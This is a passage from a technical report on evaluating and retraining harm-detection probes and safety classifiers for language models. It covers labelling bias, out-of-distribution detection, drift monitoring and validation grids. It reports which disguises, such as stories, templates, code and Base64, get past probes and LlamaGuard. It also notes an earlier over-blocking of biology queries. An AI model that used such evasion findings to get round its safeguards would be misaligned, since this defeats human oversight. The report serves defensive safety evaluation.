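On average this gives 40 × 2 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.011 × 450, or 100, which is the true number. But any single estimate can be far off. About 99% of the time, the sample from the bottom group contains no harmful exchange, so the estimate for that group is zero. The rest of the time, the sample usually contains one, and the estimate is 450 instead of 5.

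Wrong labels make this worse. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the judge will wrongly label about two of the 2,000 low-scoring exchanges as harmful. Each sampled exchange is weighted 450 times, so the developer would conclude that the probe is missing about 900 attacks. The two remedies therefore work best together, with people checking every low-scoring exchange that the judge labels harmful.

### Soft labels

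A yes-or-no label discards the judge's uncertainty, but the probe can be trained on the judge's probability directly because the cross-entropy loss works with any label $y$ between 0 and 1. If the judge gives an exchange a 0.6 probability of being harmful, a soft label of 0.6 pushes the probe's output towards 0.6, while rounding to a hard label of 1 pushes it towards certainty.

Cunningham and colleagues found little difference between soft and hard labels for their probe, but the two sets of labels came from different sources, so the test does not isolate the effect of softness. The test also used synthetic data, where the instructions used to generate each example already indicate its intended class. Soft labels may help more on live traffic, where many exchanges are ambiguous.

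They do not solve the base rate problem by themselves. A judge trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples will give probabilities that suit that mixture. To apply them to live traffic, the developer has to multiply the odds by the odds of harm in the traffic:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $p$ is the judge's probability and $q$ is the corrected one. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a judge's score of 0.999 becomes 0.09. The correction assumes that $p$ is accurate for the judge's own training mixture, and small errors in $p$ near 0 or 1 change $q$ greatly.

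### Labelling only what the old probe flagged

Flagged exchanges are few and contain most of the known harm. Labeling only these exchanges helps the new probe distinguish real attacks from false alarms, but the developer learns nothing about attacks that the old probe missed.

Suppose live traffic contains 60 harmful requests in plain wording and 40 written as stories, and the old probe is poor at detecting the stories.

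| | Plain requests | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in the traffic | 60 | 40 |
| Flagged, then labelled harmful | 54 | 4 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 36 |

Stories make up 40% of the real attacks but only 7% of the labelled ones. If the developer also tests on flagged exchanges, the old probe's recall will appear to be 100%, because the only known attacks are the ones it caught. Using unflagged traffic as harmless training data is worse, because 36 harmful stories are then labelled "harmless" and only four "harmful", so the loss is lowest when the probe scores harmful stories 0.1. Retraining would then further lower the scores of the harmful stories that the old probe missed.

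A cascade has the same bias at its first stage. The second classifier in Anthropic's system receives only the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe passes on, so its results can't be used to measure what the probe missed in the other 94.5%. Sending it a small random sample of the exchanges the probe cleared would provide some evidence of those misses and take little extra compute.

Active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which examples to label next, can also cause this problem. One common method selects examples with scores near 0.5, where a label is most informative, but it never selects an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless. Developers therefore need to include some random examples. OpenAI was already using active learning for its text moderation tool in 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov et al.) describes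 a pipeline that selects production data for labelling to find rare kinds of undesired content.

Missed attacks can also be found without the classifier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including in cyber operations, fraud and biology. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Such cases are valuable because people have examined them closely, but they over-represent attackers who were active or careless enough to attract attention.

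### Two published rounds of retraining

None of the companies discussed here has published a before-and-after test of a probe retrained on labelled live traffic. The closest examples are two updates to Fable 5's classifiers in the summer of 2026.

The first followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic does not say how many more. A developer can block a known technique by flagging more requests that resemble it, so the 99% figure means little without the change in false positives.

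The second update aimed to reduce false positives. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data created from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company also checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but did not report a miss rate.

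Each update therefore has a published figure for only one kind of error. Some of the 85% reduction presumably comes from the narrower definition of what to block, and some from a classifier that applies the definition better. Measuring recall on the same attacks before and after the update would help separate the two effects.

Both classifiers also have a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Flags in this range are false positives for the user but correct under the policy. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, while continuing to work on the classifiers' false positive rate.

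Policy changes can also make old labels wrong. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. At first, it aimed to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic let users at all access levels use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but continued to block the same work on compiled programs. A developer who had stored only "harmful" or "harmless" labels would have to judge every affected example again. Recording the activity, such as "finds vulnerabilities in source code", would let the developer update the labels by changing one rule.

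### Privacy limits

Developers can't keep and read everything users send. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 users must agree to have their prompts and outputs kept for 30 days. If data had to be deleted after 30 days, it would be hard to gather enough rare attacks, or to recompute activations when a new model arrives months later. Rules on how data can be used also matter. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic states that its training data may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted it to use. This statement is about training the language model, and a company may have different rules for safety classifiers. People who agree to share data may also differ from those who don't, and attackers have a reason to refuse.

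Removing personal data can create a distribution shift. If developers replace every name with a placeholder, the probe trains on text that differs from the traffic it will classify. The problem is worse when only one class comes from traffic, because any trace of the removal then predicts the label. Kramár and colleagues took only their harmless examples from traffic, and they do not report whether their data had such traces. Developers can reduce the risk by applying the same procedure to both classes and using realistic invented names instead of placeholders. Removal can also delete the evidence of harm, for example in a request for a particular private person's home address.

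Storing activations instead of text does not avoid these limits. The Rakuten probes detected personal data from activations, so activations retain some information about it. Developers can more safely use what reviewers learn from traffic by writing it into the policy and generating new examples from that. In the August update, for instance, Anthropic's new training data came from the rewritten constitution. Developers can keep synthetic examples for as long as they need them, but these examples bring back some of the mismatch with live traffic that retraining was meant to remove.

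## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

Retraining helps only with the kinds of input a developer has already found. But the probe scores every input, including those unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify these inputs so that the developer can treat their scores with caution.

### Confident scores on strange inputs

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. The harmful training examples cluster around (2, 2) and the harmless ones around (−2, −2), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The two numbers are equally informative, so a linear probe might use

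$$\text{score} = \sigma(x + y)$$

A typical harmful request at (2, 2) scores σ(4), or 0.982. An input at (10, −2) is almost nine standard deviations from the nearest cluster, yet it scores σ(8), or 0.9997. The second input scores higher because the sum keeps growing in the direction of the weight vector, however far the input is from the training data.

Moving an activation at right angles to the weight vector does not change the probe's score, so with equal weights (10, −2) scores the same as (4, 4). In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to the weights, and an input can be extremely unusual in any of them without changing its score. A score near 0.5 does not show that an input is unusual either, since it only means that the input is close to the boundary.

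### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

The Mahalanobis distance compares an activation with the mean $\mu$ of the training activations, taking into account how much they vary in each direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. In the example, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the mean is (0, 0) and

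$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input at (10, −2), this gives

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{5 \times 10^2 - 8 \times 10 \times (-2) + 5 \times (-2)^2}{9}} = \sqrt{75.6} = 8.7$$

| Input | Probe's score | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance from the mean | Distance from the nearest cluster's centre |
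|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.98 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 0.50 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| (10, −2) | 0.9997 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |

The first two inputs are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the second has three times the Mahalanobis distance because the training data vary mostly along the other diagonal. The third input lies in the gap between the clusters but has a distance of zero because it is at the mean of all the training data. Measuring from the nearest class centre, with the covariance within each class, avoids this problem. If the clusters are bell-shaped, about 99% of each cluster lies within 3.0 of its centre, so a threshold of 3.0 would flag the second and fourth inputs.

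The covariance matrix is harder to estimate for real activations. With 4,096 numbers per activation, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and inverting it requires more than 4,096 examples. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a monitor that avoids this problem by using only each number's mean and standard deviation within a layer. Vector length can also distort the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 image models and found that scaling all vectors to the same length made detection more accurate and more consistent.

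Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. If $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training activation, the distance is

$$d_k(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$$

Comparing a new input with 100,000 stored activations takes about 410 million multiplications, while the Mahalanobis distance takes 17 million. Both are small next to the billions of operations that an 8-billion-parameter model performs for every token. A fixed distance threshold can fail if some kinds of training example are packed more tightly than others. The local outlier factor, one of the methods in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), addresses this by comparing the density of examples around an input with the density around its neighbours.

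The third method trains $M$ probes and measures how much their sums $z_m$ disagree:

$$u(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(z_m(x) - \bar z(x)\right)^2}$$

Suppose three probes compute the sums $x + y$, $1.3x + 0.7y$ and $0.7x + 1.3y$. At (2, 2) all three sums are 4. At (10, −2) they are 8, 11.6 and 4.4, so $u$ rises from 0 to 2.9. But the final scores at (10, −2) all lie between 0.988 and 1, so a developer who compared scores instead of sums would see almost no disagreement.

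The probes also have to differ from one another. Fomin notes in *When Benchmarks Lie* that his logistic regression is deterministic, so changing the random seed would produce identical probes. Training on different samples or datasets would produce different ones, but standard training penalises large weights, so every probe would still give almost no weight to a direction that barely varies in the training data. The probes would therefore disagree little about an input that is unusual only in such a direction.

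Disagreement can come from a lack of similar examples or from an ambiguous input. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) introduced a probe that separates these two kinds of uncertainty. More labelled data would help where similar examples are lacking, but for a harm probe, ambiguous inputs may need a clearer policy.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A developer ultimately wants to know where the probe is wrong, but these methods only measure how unusual an input is.

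| | Probe is right | Probe is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | flags a plain request for malware | flags a harmless prompt that differs by one word from a harmful training example |
| Unfamiliar input | clears a recipe in a language absent from training | clears an attack written as a story |

Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts belong in the top right cell. A distance detector would probably not flag them, because they closely resemble the training data. Much live traffic may belong in the bottom left cell. A detector that treated every language except English as unfamiliar would flag 47% of WildChat's turns, even without flagging long documents or code.

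Suppose 30% of 100,000 requests are unfamiliar, and the probe is wrong on 2% of those and 0.5% of the rest. A perfect detector of unfamiliar requests would flag 30,000 requests, including 600 that the probe gets wrong, and miss the probe's other 350 errors. The probe would be right on 98% of the flagged requests, even though it is four times as likely to be wrong on them as on the rest.

A developer could compare new inputs with last month's traffic instead of the probe's training data. This needs no labels, and far fewer inputs would look unusual. But it detects what is new to the service, so it may miss kinds of requests that users send every day but that are absent from the training data.

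Fomin's results give some reason to expect that such inputs can be detected. His dataset-identity classifier shows that activations differ between sources, but it was trained on labelled examples of every source, and a detector would have none from a new source. The average similarity between activations was 0.75 within a dataset and 0.66 between datasets, so the difference is not large.

### Distance as a measure of harm

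Several studies use these distances to classify harm, which is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Fomin tested a method from *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) that compares an input's Mahalanobis distances to the centres of the harmful and harmless training examples. On datasets left out of training, the method was 76.0% accurate, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. It did much worse than logistic regression on two sets of hidden instructions, BIPIA (32% compared with 63%) and LLMail (34% compared with 71%), but better on all five harmless datasets.

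This result is weak evidence about novelty detection, because the method uses only the difference between an input's distances to the harmful and harmless centres. In the two-number example, the input at (10, −2) is 8.9 from the harmful centre and 12 from the harmless one, so the method would classify it as harmful with near certainty, although it is far from both.

Other researchers use only harmless examples and treat distance from them as a sign of harm. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) tested this on activations from six models. Mahalanobis distance separated safe from unsafe inputs with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.91, much worse than the 0.97 to 0.99 of a linear probe trained on labelled examples of both. The paper's own methods group sparse autoencoder features into clusters and measure distance within a small set of features. On Llama-3-8B,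 this raised the AUC from 0.913 to 0.937, still below the linear probe's range.

A high AUC may also come from differences between datasets. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used embeddings from three separate text models, instead of the monitored model's activations, to measure how unusual a prompt is. They compared prompts with about 40,000 harmless instructions from sources such as Alpaca and Dolly. The AUC was about 0.99 on a set of hateful and offensive tweets, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on XSTest. In each test the harmless examples came from the instruction datasets, so the method could detect the tweets just by recognising that they are not instructions. XSTest's questions look much more like ordinary requests.

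Harmful inputs can even be less unusual than harmless ones. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) summarised how a small model's activations change from layer to layer in nine numbers, then used them to measure each input's distance from harmless examples, comparing only inputs of similar length. On hate speech, the distance had an AUC of 0.444, worse than guessing, while a linear classifier using the same nine numbers reached 0.644. The pattern was the same on ToxicChat, with AUCs of 0.457 and 0.656, although the distance result there could be due to chance. Spam was farther from the harmless examples than non-spam, as expected.

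The explanation is that a group's average squared distance has two parts:

$$\text{mean } d^2 = (\text{distance of the group's centre})^2 + \text{spread around that centre}$$

With nine standardised numbers, harmless inputs have an average squared distance of about 9 from the reference. A harmful group whose centre is 1 unit away but whose spread adds only 7 averages 8, so its members tend to lie closer to the reference than harmless inputs do. Saghir found that harmful inputs had a more distant centre and a tighter spread in both datasets.

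He also showed that length can make a detector look better than it is. One existing method, which he adapted to read inputs, had an AUC of 0.919 on spam, but this fell to 0.530 after he matched the lengths of the spam and ordinary messages.

### A detector on a safety classifier

None of the studies discussed here tests whether a detector of unfamiliar inputs identifies a harm probe's errors. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) come closest in *AdaptiveGuard*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They then measured the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the nearer of the two class centres, and set the threshold for unfamiliarity at the 99th percentile of the training distances.

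The test contained 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. The detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. It did better overall than three alternatives, including variance across an ensemble. These figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, more than three times the 1% the threshold was meant to allow. A threshold set on the training data can therefore flag more ordinary prompts than intended in new data, even when those data come from the same source.

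The experiment was easier than live traffic in two ways. The classifier had trained on 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unusual input, and the test contained no unfamiliar harmless prompts. Its ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, while several of the jailbreaks wrap a request in a long template. A detector that flagged any long prompt might have done well on these jailbreaks, but it would also flag long harmless prompts, such as a pasted recipe.

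With little extra work, a developer could sort the prompts in a leave-one-dataset-out test by their distance from the training data and check whether the probe's error rate rises with distance. If it doesn't, the detector may still find new kinds of traffic, but it does not identify unreliable scores.

### Second opinions, labels and alerts

If a detector flags an input, the system can abstain, or ignore the probe's score. Someone still has to decide what happens to the request. Letting it through allows attackers to get past the probe by making their requests look strange, while blocking it also blocks harmless requests written in rare languages.

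Abstention also makes the remaining results look better. *SIFT* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The system abstained on 51% of cases, more often on long texts and after a change of language, so the cases it judged were easier than average. A probe that is 95% accurate on the half of traffic it judges may be only 75% accurate on the other half. Reporting the 95% figure without the abstention rate would hide this difference.

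A system can pass inputs flagged as unlike the training data to a language-model classifier, which checks them again before the user gets an answer. In a cascade, this lets the second stage check attacks that the probe confidently clears, if the detector flags them. But it can be expensive. Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so a detector that raised this to 50% would increase the cost of the second stage about ninefold.

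The second classifier may fail on the same inputs. Yang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard caught 72% of 100 plain harmful prompts, but 50% when they put the prompts in a template, 20% inside code and 12% in Base64, a common text encoding. A developer therefore needs to check that the second classifier handles the kinds of input the detector sends it.

Queuing flagged inputs for labelling takes less computation but does not help with the current request. It works best when the developer groups near-identical inputs first, so reviewers don't label the same automated prompt hundreds of times. Yang and colleagues retrained their classifier on the detected jailbreaks one at a time, and it typically reached its best detection rate on each kind after two updates. But every input they retrained on was an attack. On live traffic, labelling everything unusual as unsafe would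 teach the classifier to block unusual requests, so a judge or reviewer has to supply the label.

Drift monitoring looks for changes in traffic as a whole. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of scores below each value $s$ today, $F_{\text{today}}(s)$, with the share in a reference period:

$$D = \max_s \left|F_{\text{today}}(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)\right|$$

With 100,000 scores in each period, the usual 5% significance test raises an alert when $D$ exceeds about 0.006. An ordinary difference between weekdays and weekends could easily be that large, so a developer should base the threshold on the variation between normal days.

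Small changes that last are easier to detect with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which today's average score exceeds its normal level. With $k = 0.5$ and an alert at 5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation triggers an alert in ten days, while a single day at three standard deviations adds 2.5, which shrinks once scores return to normal. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines both tests with a third that compares the mix of predicted labels in each window of 50 decisions with the usual mix. It uses simulations to set alert levels so that at most 5% of unchanged streams raise a false alarm. The system monitors models that choose between fixed options, not harm probes.

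Monitoring scores alone misses some changes. If typical harmful requests moved from (2, 2) to (6, −2) in the two-number example, every score would stay the same, so a developer should also track distances. Rare attacks barely change the distribution of scores or distances. A hundred new attacks among a million requests change $D$ by at most 0.0001, so these alerts are more likely to reveal a new customer, language or script than a new way of asking for a weapon.

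## Validating a probe before relying on it

Drift alerts help only after a probe is deployed. Before deploying it, a developer needs evidence that its error rates will be acceptable on live traffic. No single test provides that evidence, but a sequence of eight steps provides most of it.

1. Write the harm policy and the highest acceptable error rates. Every later result counts disagreements with this policy.
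2. Keep whole data sources out of training, because a random split shares authors and formatting with the training data.
3. Build a grid of test sets that each contain one kind of shift, so that a failure points to its cause.
4. Train a bag-of-words classifier on the same data. If it does as well as the probe, the test may only measure vocabulary.
5. Choose the random seed and the threshold on data that differ from both the training and the test data. Otherwise, these choices will suit the test data better than they suit new traffic.
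6. Run the test sets once and compare each cell of the grid with its own limit.
7. Run the probe in shadow deployment to find false positives on inputs that nobody thought to test.
8. Repeat the tests after every change of language model, because the activations change with it.

Public bodies have published some guidance on this kind of work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) proposes principles for testing protections against misuse. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) adds an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, collects gaps and open questions from three workshops and a literature review. It quotes practitioners who repeatedly called for guidance on monitoring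 methods, so developers probably still have to work out many details themselves.

### Policy and labels

The policy has to define whether the probe judges requests or sessions, since a rate per request can't be compared with a rate per session. It also has to be clear enough for people to apply consistently. If each labeller mislabels 3% of dual-use requests, two labellers will disagree on about 6% of them, and a perfect probe will appear to be wrong on 3%. Having two people label the same few hundred examples reveals inconsistent labelling early, and their disagreements show which clauses of the policy need rewriting.

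### Google DeepMind's split

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyber-attack probes on nine kinds of data. They used only some of these for training and for validation, which here means choosing seeds and thresholds. The last column gives the selected probe's error on each test set.

| Kind of data | In training | In validation | Error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | yes | yes | 0.7% flagged |
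| Long harmless prompts | no | no | 1.2% flagged |
| Harmless security questions | yes | no | 6.7% flagged |
| Harmless security conversations | yes | no | 11.5% flagged |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | 8.6% missed |
| Attack conversations | yes | no | 26.3% missed |
| Long attacks | no | no | 3.0% missed |
| Known jailbreak transformations | no | no | 2.4% missed |
| Narratives | no | no | 42.5% missed |

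No prompt appears in more than one split. For ordinary requests, validation used only ones unrelated to coding, and the test used only coding requests. The four kinds of data that appear only in the test show how the probe handles a shift its developers did not train for.

It is unclear whether the validation set included attack conversations, long prompts, jailbreak transformations and narratives. The paper's list of sample sizes gives validation counts for all four, but its overview excludes them from validation. If the team used them to choose thresholds, the test was easier than the table suggests.

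Altered versions of a prompt can also leak between splits, which is why the team had to drop most of its long attacks. Developers can avoid this loss by splitting the original requests before altering them.

### A wider grid

The split has no rows for language, chat template or harms other than cyber-attacks. The long prompts are synthetic and nearly all close to a million tokens, so they provide little evidence of how a probe performs on ordinary documents. A probe for a general chatbot would need to be tested on a wider range of cases.

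| Shift | How to build the test set |
|---|---|
| Language | translate the same harmful and harmless requests, and have speakers check the labels |
| Chat template | score the same requests with and without a system prompt and tool calls |
| Length | place the same requests in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of harmless text |
| Turns | spread requests over several turns, and include everyday conversations |
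| Domain | leave one whole kind of harm out of training |
| Hard negatives | write harmless requests that come close to breaking each clause of the policy |
| Disguise | apply the same story or cipher to harmful and harmless requests |

Each altered set needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Otherwise, a probe that flags every unusual input will appear to detect harm.

Testing every combination is impractical, because seven shifts with three levels each would make 2,187 combinations. Developers can instead change one thing at a time, then add the combinations they expect in their own traffic, such as long documents in Russian.

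### Baselines

The naive Bayes classifier that Wang and colleagues used is a suitable bag-of-words baseline, since it nearly matched their probes on familiar data. Running it on every cell of the grid shows where the probe improves on it. If the two do equally well on translated requests, for example, the translations may have kept obvious keywords.

A badly trained baseline can make a new probe look better than it is. Kramár and colleagues also compared their designs on public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news. Their linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.94. They attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Their linear probes for cyber-attacks may have the same problem, in which case the advantage of the newer designs is smaller than it appears.

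The same experiment shows why the grid is necessary. Attention pooling was among the best designs on these familiar datasets, but a developer who chose it for that reason would have deployed a probe that misses 88% of long cyber-attacks.

### Choosing among 100 seeds

Neural-network probes start from random weights, so training the same design twice gives two different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation loss. This lowered test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical seed, though the median improvement was only 0.3 points. The choice of design mattered more, as the best design's test error was nearly four points lower than the mean-pooled linear probe's.

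Validation loss was an imperfect guide to which seed would perform best on the test set. The selected probe had a test error of 2.6%, compared with 2.2% for its best seed. For the linear probe with a moving average, the chosen seed had an error of 8.6%, slightly worse than the typical 8.4% and well above the best seed's 4.7%. The validation data probably contained too few examples of what the moving-average probe gets wrong, such as long harmless prompts and security conversations. A developer can identify the best seed only from the test results, and using them to choose a seed would make the test unfair.

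Choosing the seed with the best validation result also makes that result look too good. If 100 probes all have a true miss rate of 10%, their measured rates on 480 attacks will have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If their errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 6.6% on average. The developer would see an improvement of more than three points that is due only to chance, and would need separate test data to correct the estimate.

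### Moving a threshold to new data

The best threshold can be very different on new data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin found the threshold that gave the highest F1 score for each left-out dataset. It was 0.01 for BIPIA's hidden instructions and 0.73 for a mixed set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Using 0.5 everywhere lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA but by less than one point on the mixed set.

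Across all the left-out data, a threshold of 0.01 gave an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.79 at 0.5. This does not make 0.01 a good choice for live traffic, because F1 depends on the base rate and 47% of these prompts were malicious. The probe already flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts at 0.5, and it would flag more at 0.01. For live traffic, a developer should first set a limit on false positives and then choose the lowest threshold that meets it on realistic harmless data.

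Even realistic data give only an approximate threshold. The thresholds that Cunningham and colleagues set on WildChat led to fewer refusals in production than on WildChat. This error did not cause excess refusals, but lower thresholds might have caught more attacks without exceeding the intended refusal rate.

### A limit for every cell

The selected probe in the Google study has a weighted overall error of 2.64%, but it misses 42.5% of narratives. The two sets of ordinary harmless prompts carry 78% of the weight and narratives carry 4%, so the average can stay low even when the probe often fails on narratives.

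The average is even more misleading under the researchers' earlier weights. Attention pooling has an overall error of 0.94%, the same as prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it misses 92% of long attacks and 60% of attack conversations. The ranking also depends on the weights. A version of the selected probe with 20 attention heads ranks first under the earlier weights and seventh under the later ones. A developer who sets the weights after seeing the results can therefore choose ones that favour a preferred probe.

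Separate limits prevent a good result in one cell from hiding a bad one in another. Suppose a developer allows false positives on up to 1% of ordinary prompts and 10% of hard negatives, and misses on up to 15% of attacks. The selected probe then fails four of its nine tests: long harmless prompts, harmless security conversations, attack conversations, and narratives. The developer can add training data for these inputs, send them to a second classifier, or use the probe only where it passed.

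Kramár and colleagues tried fixed limits on false positives but found them confusing, because a tiny change in one rate could turn a pass into a failure. This is a drawback when comparing thousands of designs. But for a final decision on one probe, the developer needs a pass or fail result, with each test large enough to make that result reliable.

### How many harmless examples

If a probe's true false positive rate is $p$, the chance that it flags none of $n$ independent harmless inputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ with 95% confidence:

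$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. Even a probe with a true rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, would fail this test 45% of the time. A larger sample can allow for a few false alarms.

| False alarms allowed | Upper bound on the rate | Harmless inputs needed to show less than 0.05% | Chance that a probe with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
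|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 6,000 | 55% |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 12,600 | 87% |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 21,000 | 98% |

Live traffic can supply these inputs with little work, because people only have to read the exchanges that the probe flags to check whether any are harmful.

### How many harmful examples

The same formula applies to missed attacks. If a probe catches all of 60 harmful inputs, its miss rate is probably below 5%. Few probes will do that on a difficult cell. If a probe misses six of the 60, 60 examples give only a rough estimate, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%.

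A developer who tests many cells needs more examples in each. With eight independent cells and a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is about 34%. Keeping the overall chance at 5% raises the bound from 3/n to about 5.1/n, so each cell needs around 100 harmful examples without a miss instead of 60.

These formulas assume independent examples, but altered copies of one request tend to succeed or fail together. If each request has $m$ versions and the results for two versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth only

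$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Kramár and colleagues made their 17,108 transformed attacks from roughly 900 requests, or about 19 versions of each. If results for versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.3, the full set would be about as informative as 2,700 independent attacks.

The 60 harmful examples are much harder to find in live traffic than to write. At a base rate of one in 10,000, finding them would require a random sample of about 600,000 exchanges, all of which would need labels. A judge could do most of the labeling, but its false positives would outnumber the real attacks.

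### Sampling by score

Finding harmful exchanges takes far fewer labels when the sample is drawn from those the probe scores highly. Suppose the probe passes the highest-scoring 1% of exchanges to a second classifier and clears the rest. If 0.8% of the exchanges it passes on are harmful, labelling 7,500 of them yields 60 harmful ones. Random sampling would require 80 times as many labels to find the same number.

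The developer can use these 60 to test the second classifier or to compare thresholds within the top group, but would also need to label a sample of the cleared traffic to measure how many attacks the probe clears. For every million exchanges overall, the top group contains 80 harmful ones. The table shows what the developer can conclude if the cleared sample contains no harmful exchanges.

| Cleared exchanges labelled, none harmful | Harmful exchanges the probe may still clear, per million | Lowest recall consistent with the result |
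|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 297 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 73% |
| 705,000 | 4 | 95% |

Showing high recall this way takes more labels than the random sample did. Sampling by score saves work only if the developer assumes low-scoring traffic contains almost no harm. That assumption fails for the attacks that matter most here, such as stories the probe confidently scores as harmless.

A second classifier can help estimate a probe's recall with less work. Suppose the probe finds 80 real attacks, a text classifier finds 60, and 48 appear in both groups. The probe found 48 of the text classifier's 60, which suggests a recall of 80% and a total of about 100 attacks. This assumes that the two classifiers miss attacks independently. If both tend to miss the same attacks, the true recall is lower. The estimate is most useful when the classifiers work differently, as a probe and a text classifier do.

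### The shadow run

The developer can use a shadow run to refine the approximate threshold from step 5. The new threshold is the score that 0.05% of live exchanges exceed, and finding it needs no labels if nearly all traffic is harmless. About 800,000 exchanges give 400 scores above that level, enough to set the flag rate to within about 10% of the target. A busy service may collect these in hours, but the run should last several weeks to cover weekends, new customers and changes in what users ask. Testing the new threshold on a later period shows whether the flag rate stays close to 0.05%.

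Moving the threshold changes recall in every cell, so the developer has to check the grid again. If the probe flags too much traffic in the shadow run and the developer raises the threshold, the probe may now fail on translated attacks, where it narrowly passed before.

The flag rate also needs to be broken down by language, length, product and customer, because the average can hide a high rate for a small group such as security professionals.

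### From left-out datasets to live traffic

None of the harm-probe studies discussed here reports a probe's accuracy on both left-out datasets and labelled live traffic. Fomin warns that results on left-out datasets can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. If the datasets were built the same way, the test understates how much accuracy the probe will lose. AdvBench and HarmBench were built similarly, so a test that leaves out only one of them misses most of the loss. If the datasets differ from live traffic, the result may be wrong either way. For instance, a poor result on password extraction is irrelevant to a service with no passwords to protect.

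The final probe may do better than these tests suggest, because it usually trains on every source, including those that each test round left out. But it may do worse against real attackers, who adapt to the probe in ways that a fixed dataset can't capture. Fomin therefore recommends adding adversarial tests and continued red-teaming, and warns that a small loss on left-out datasets does not guarantee safety.

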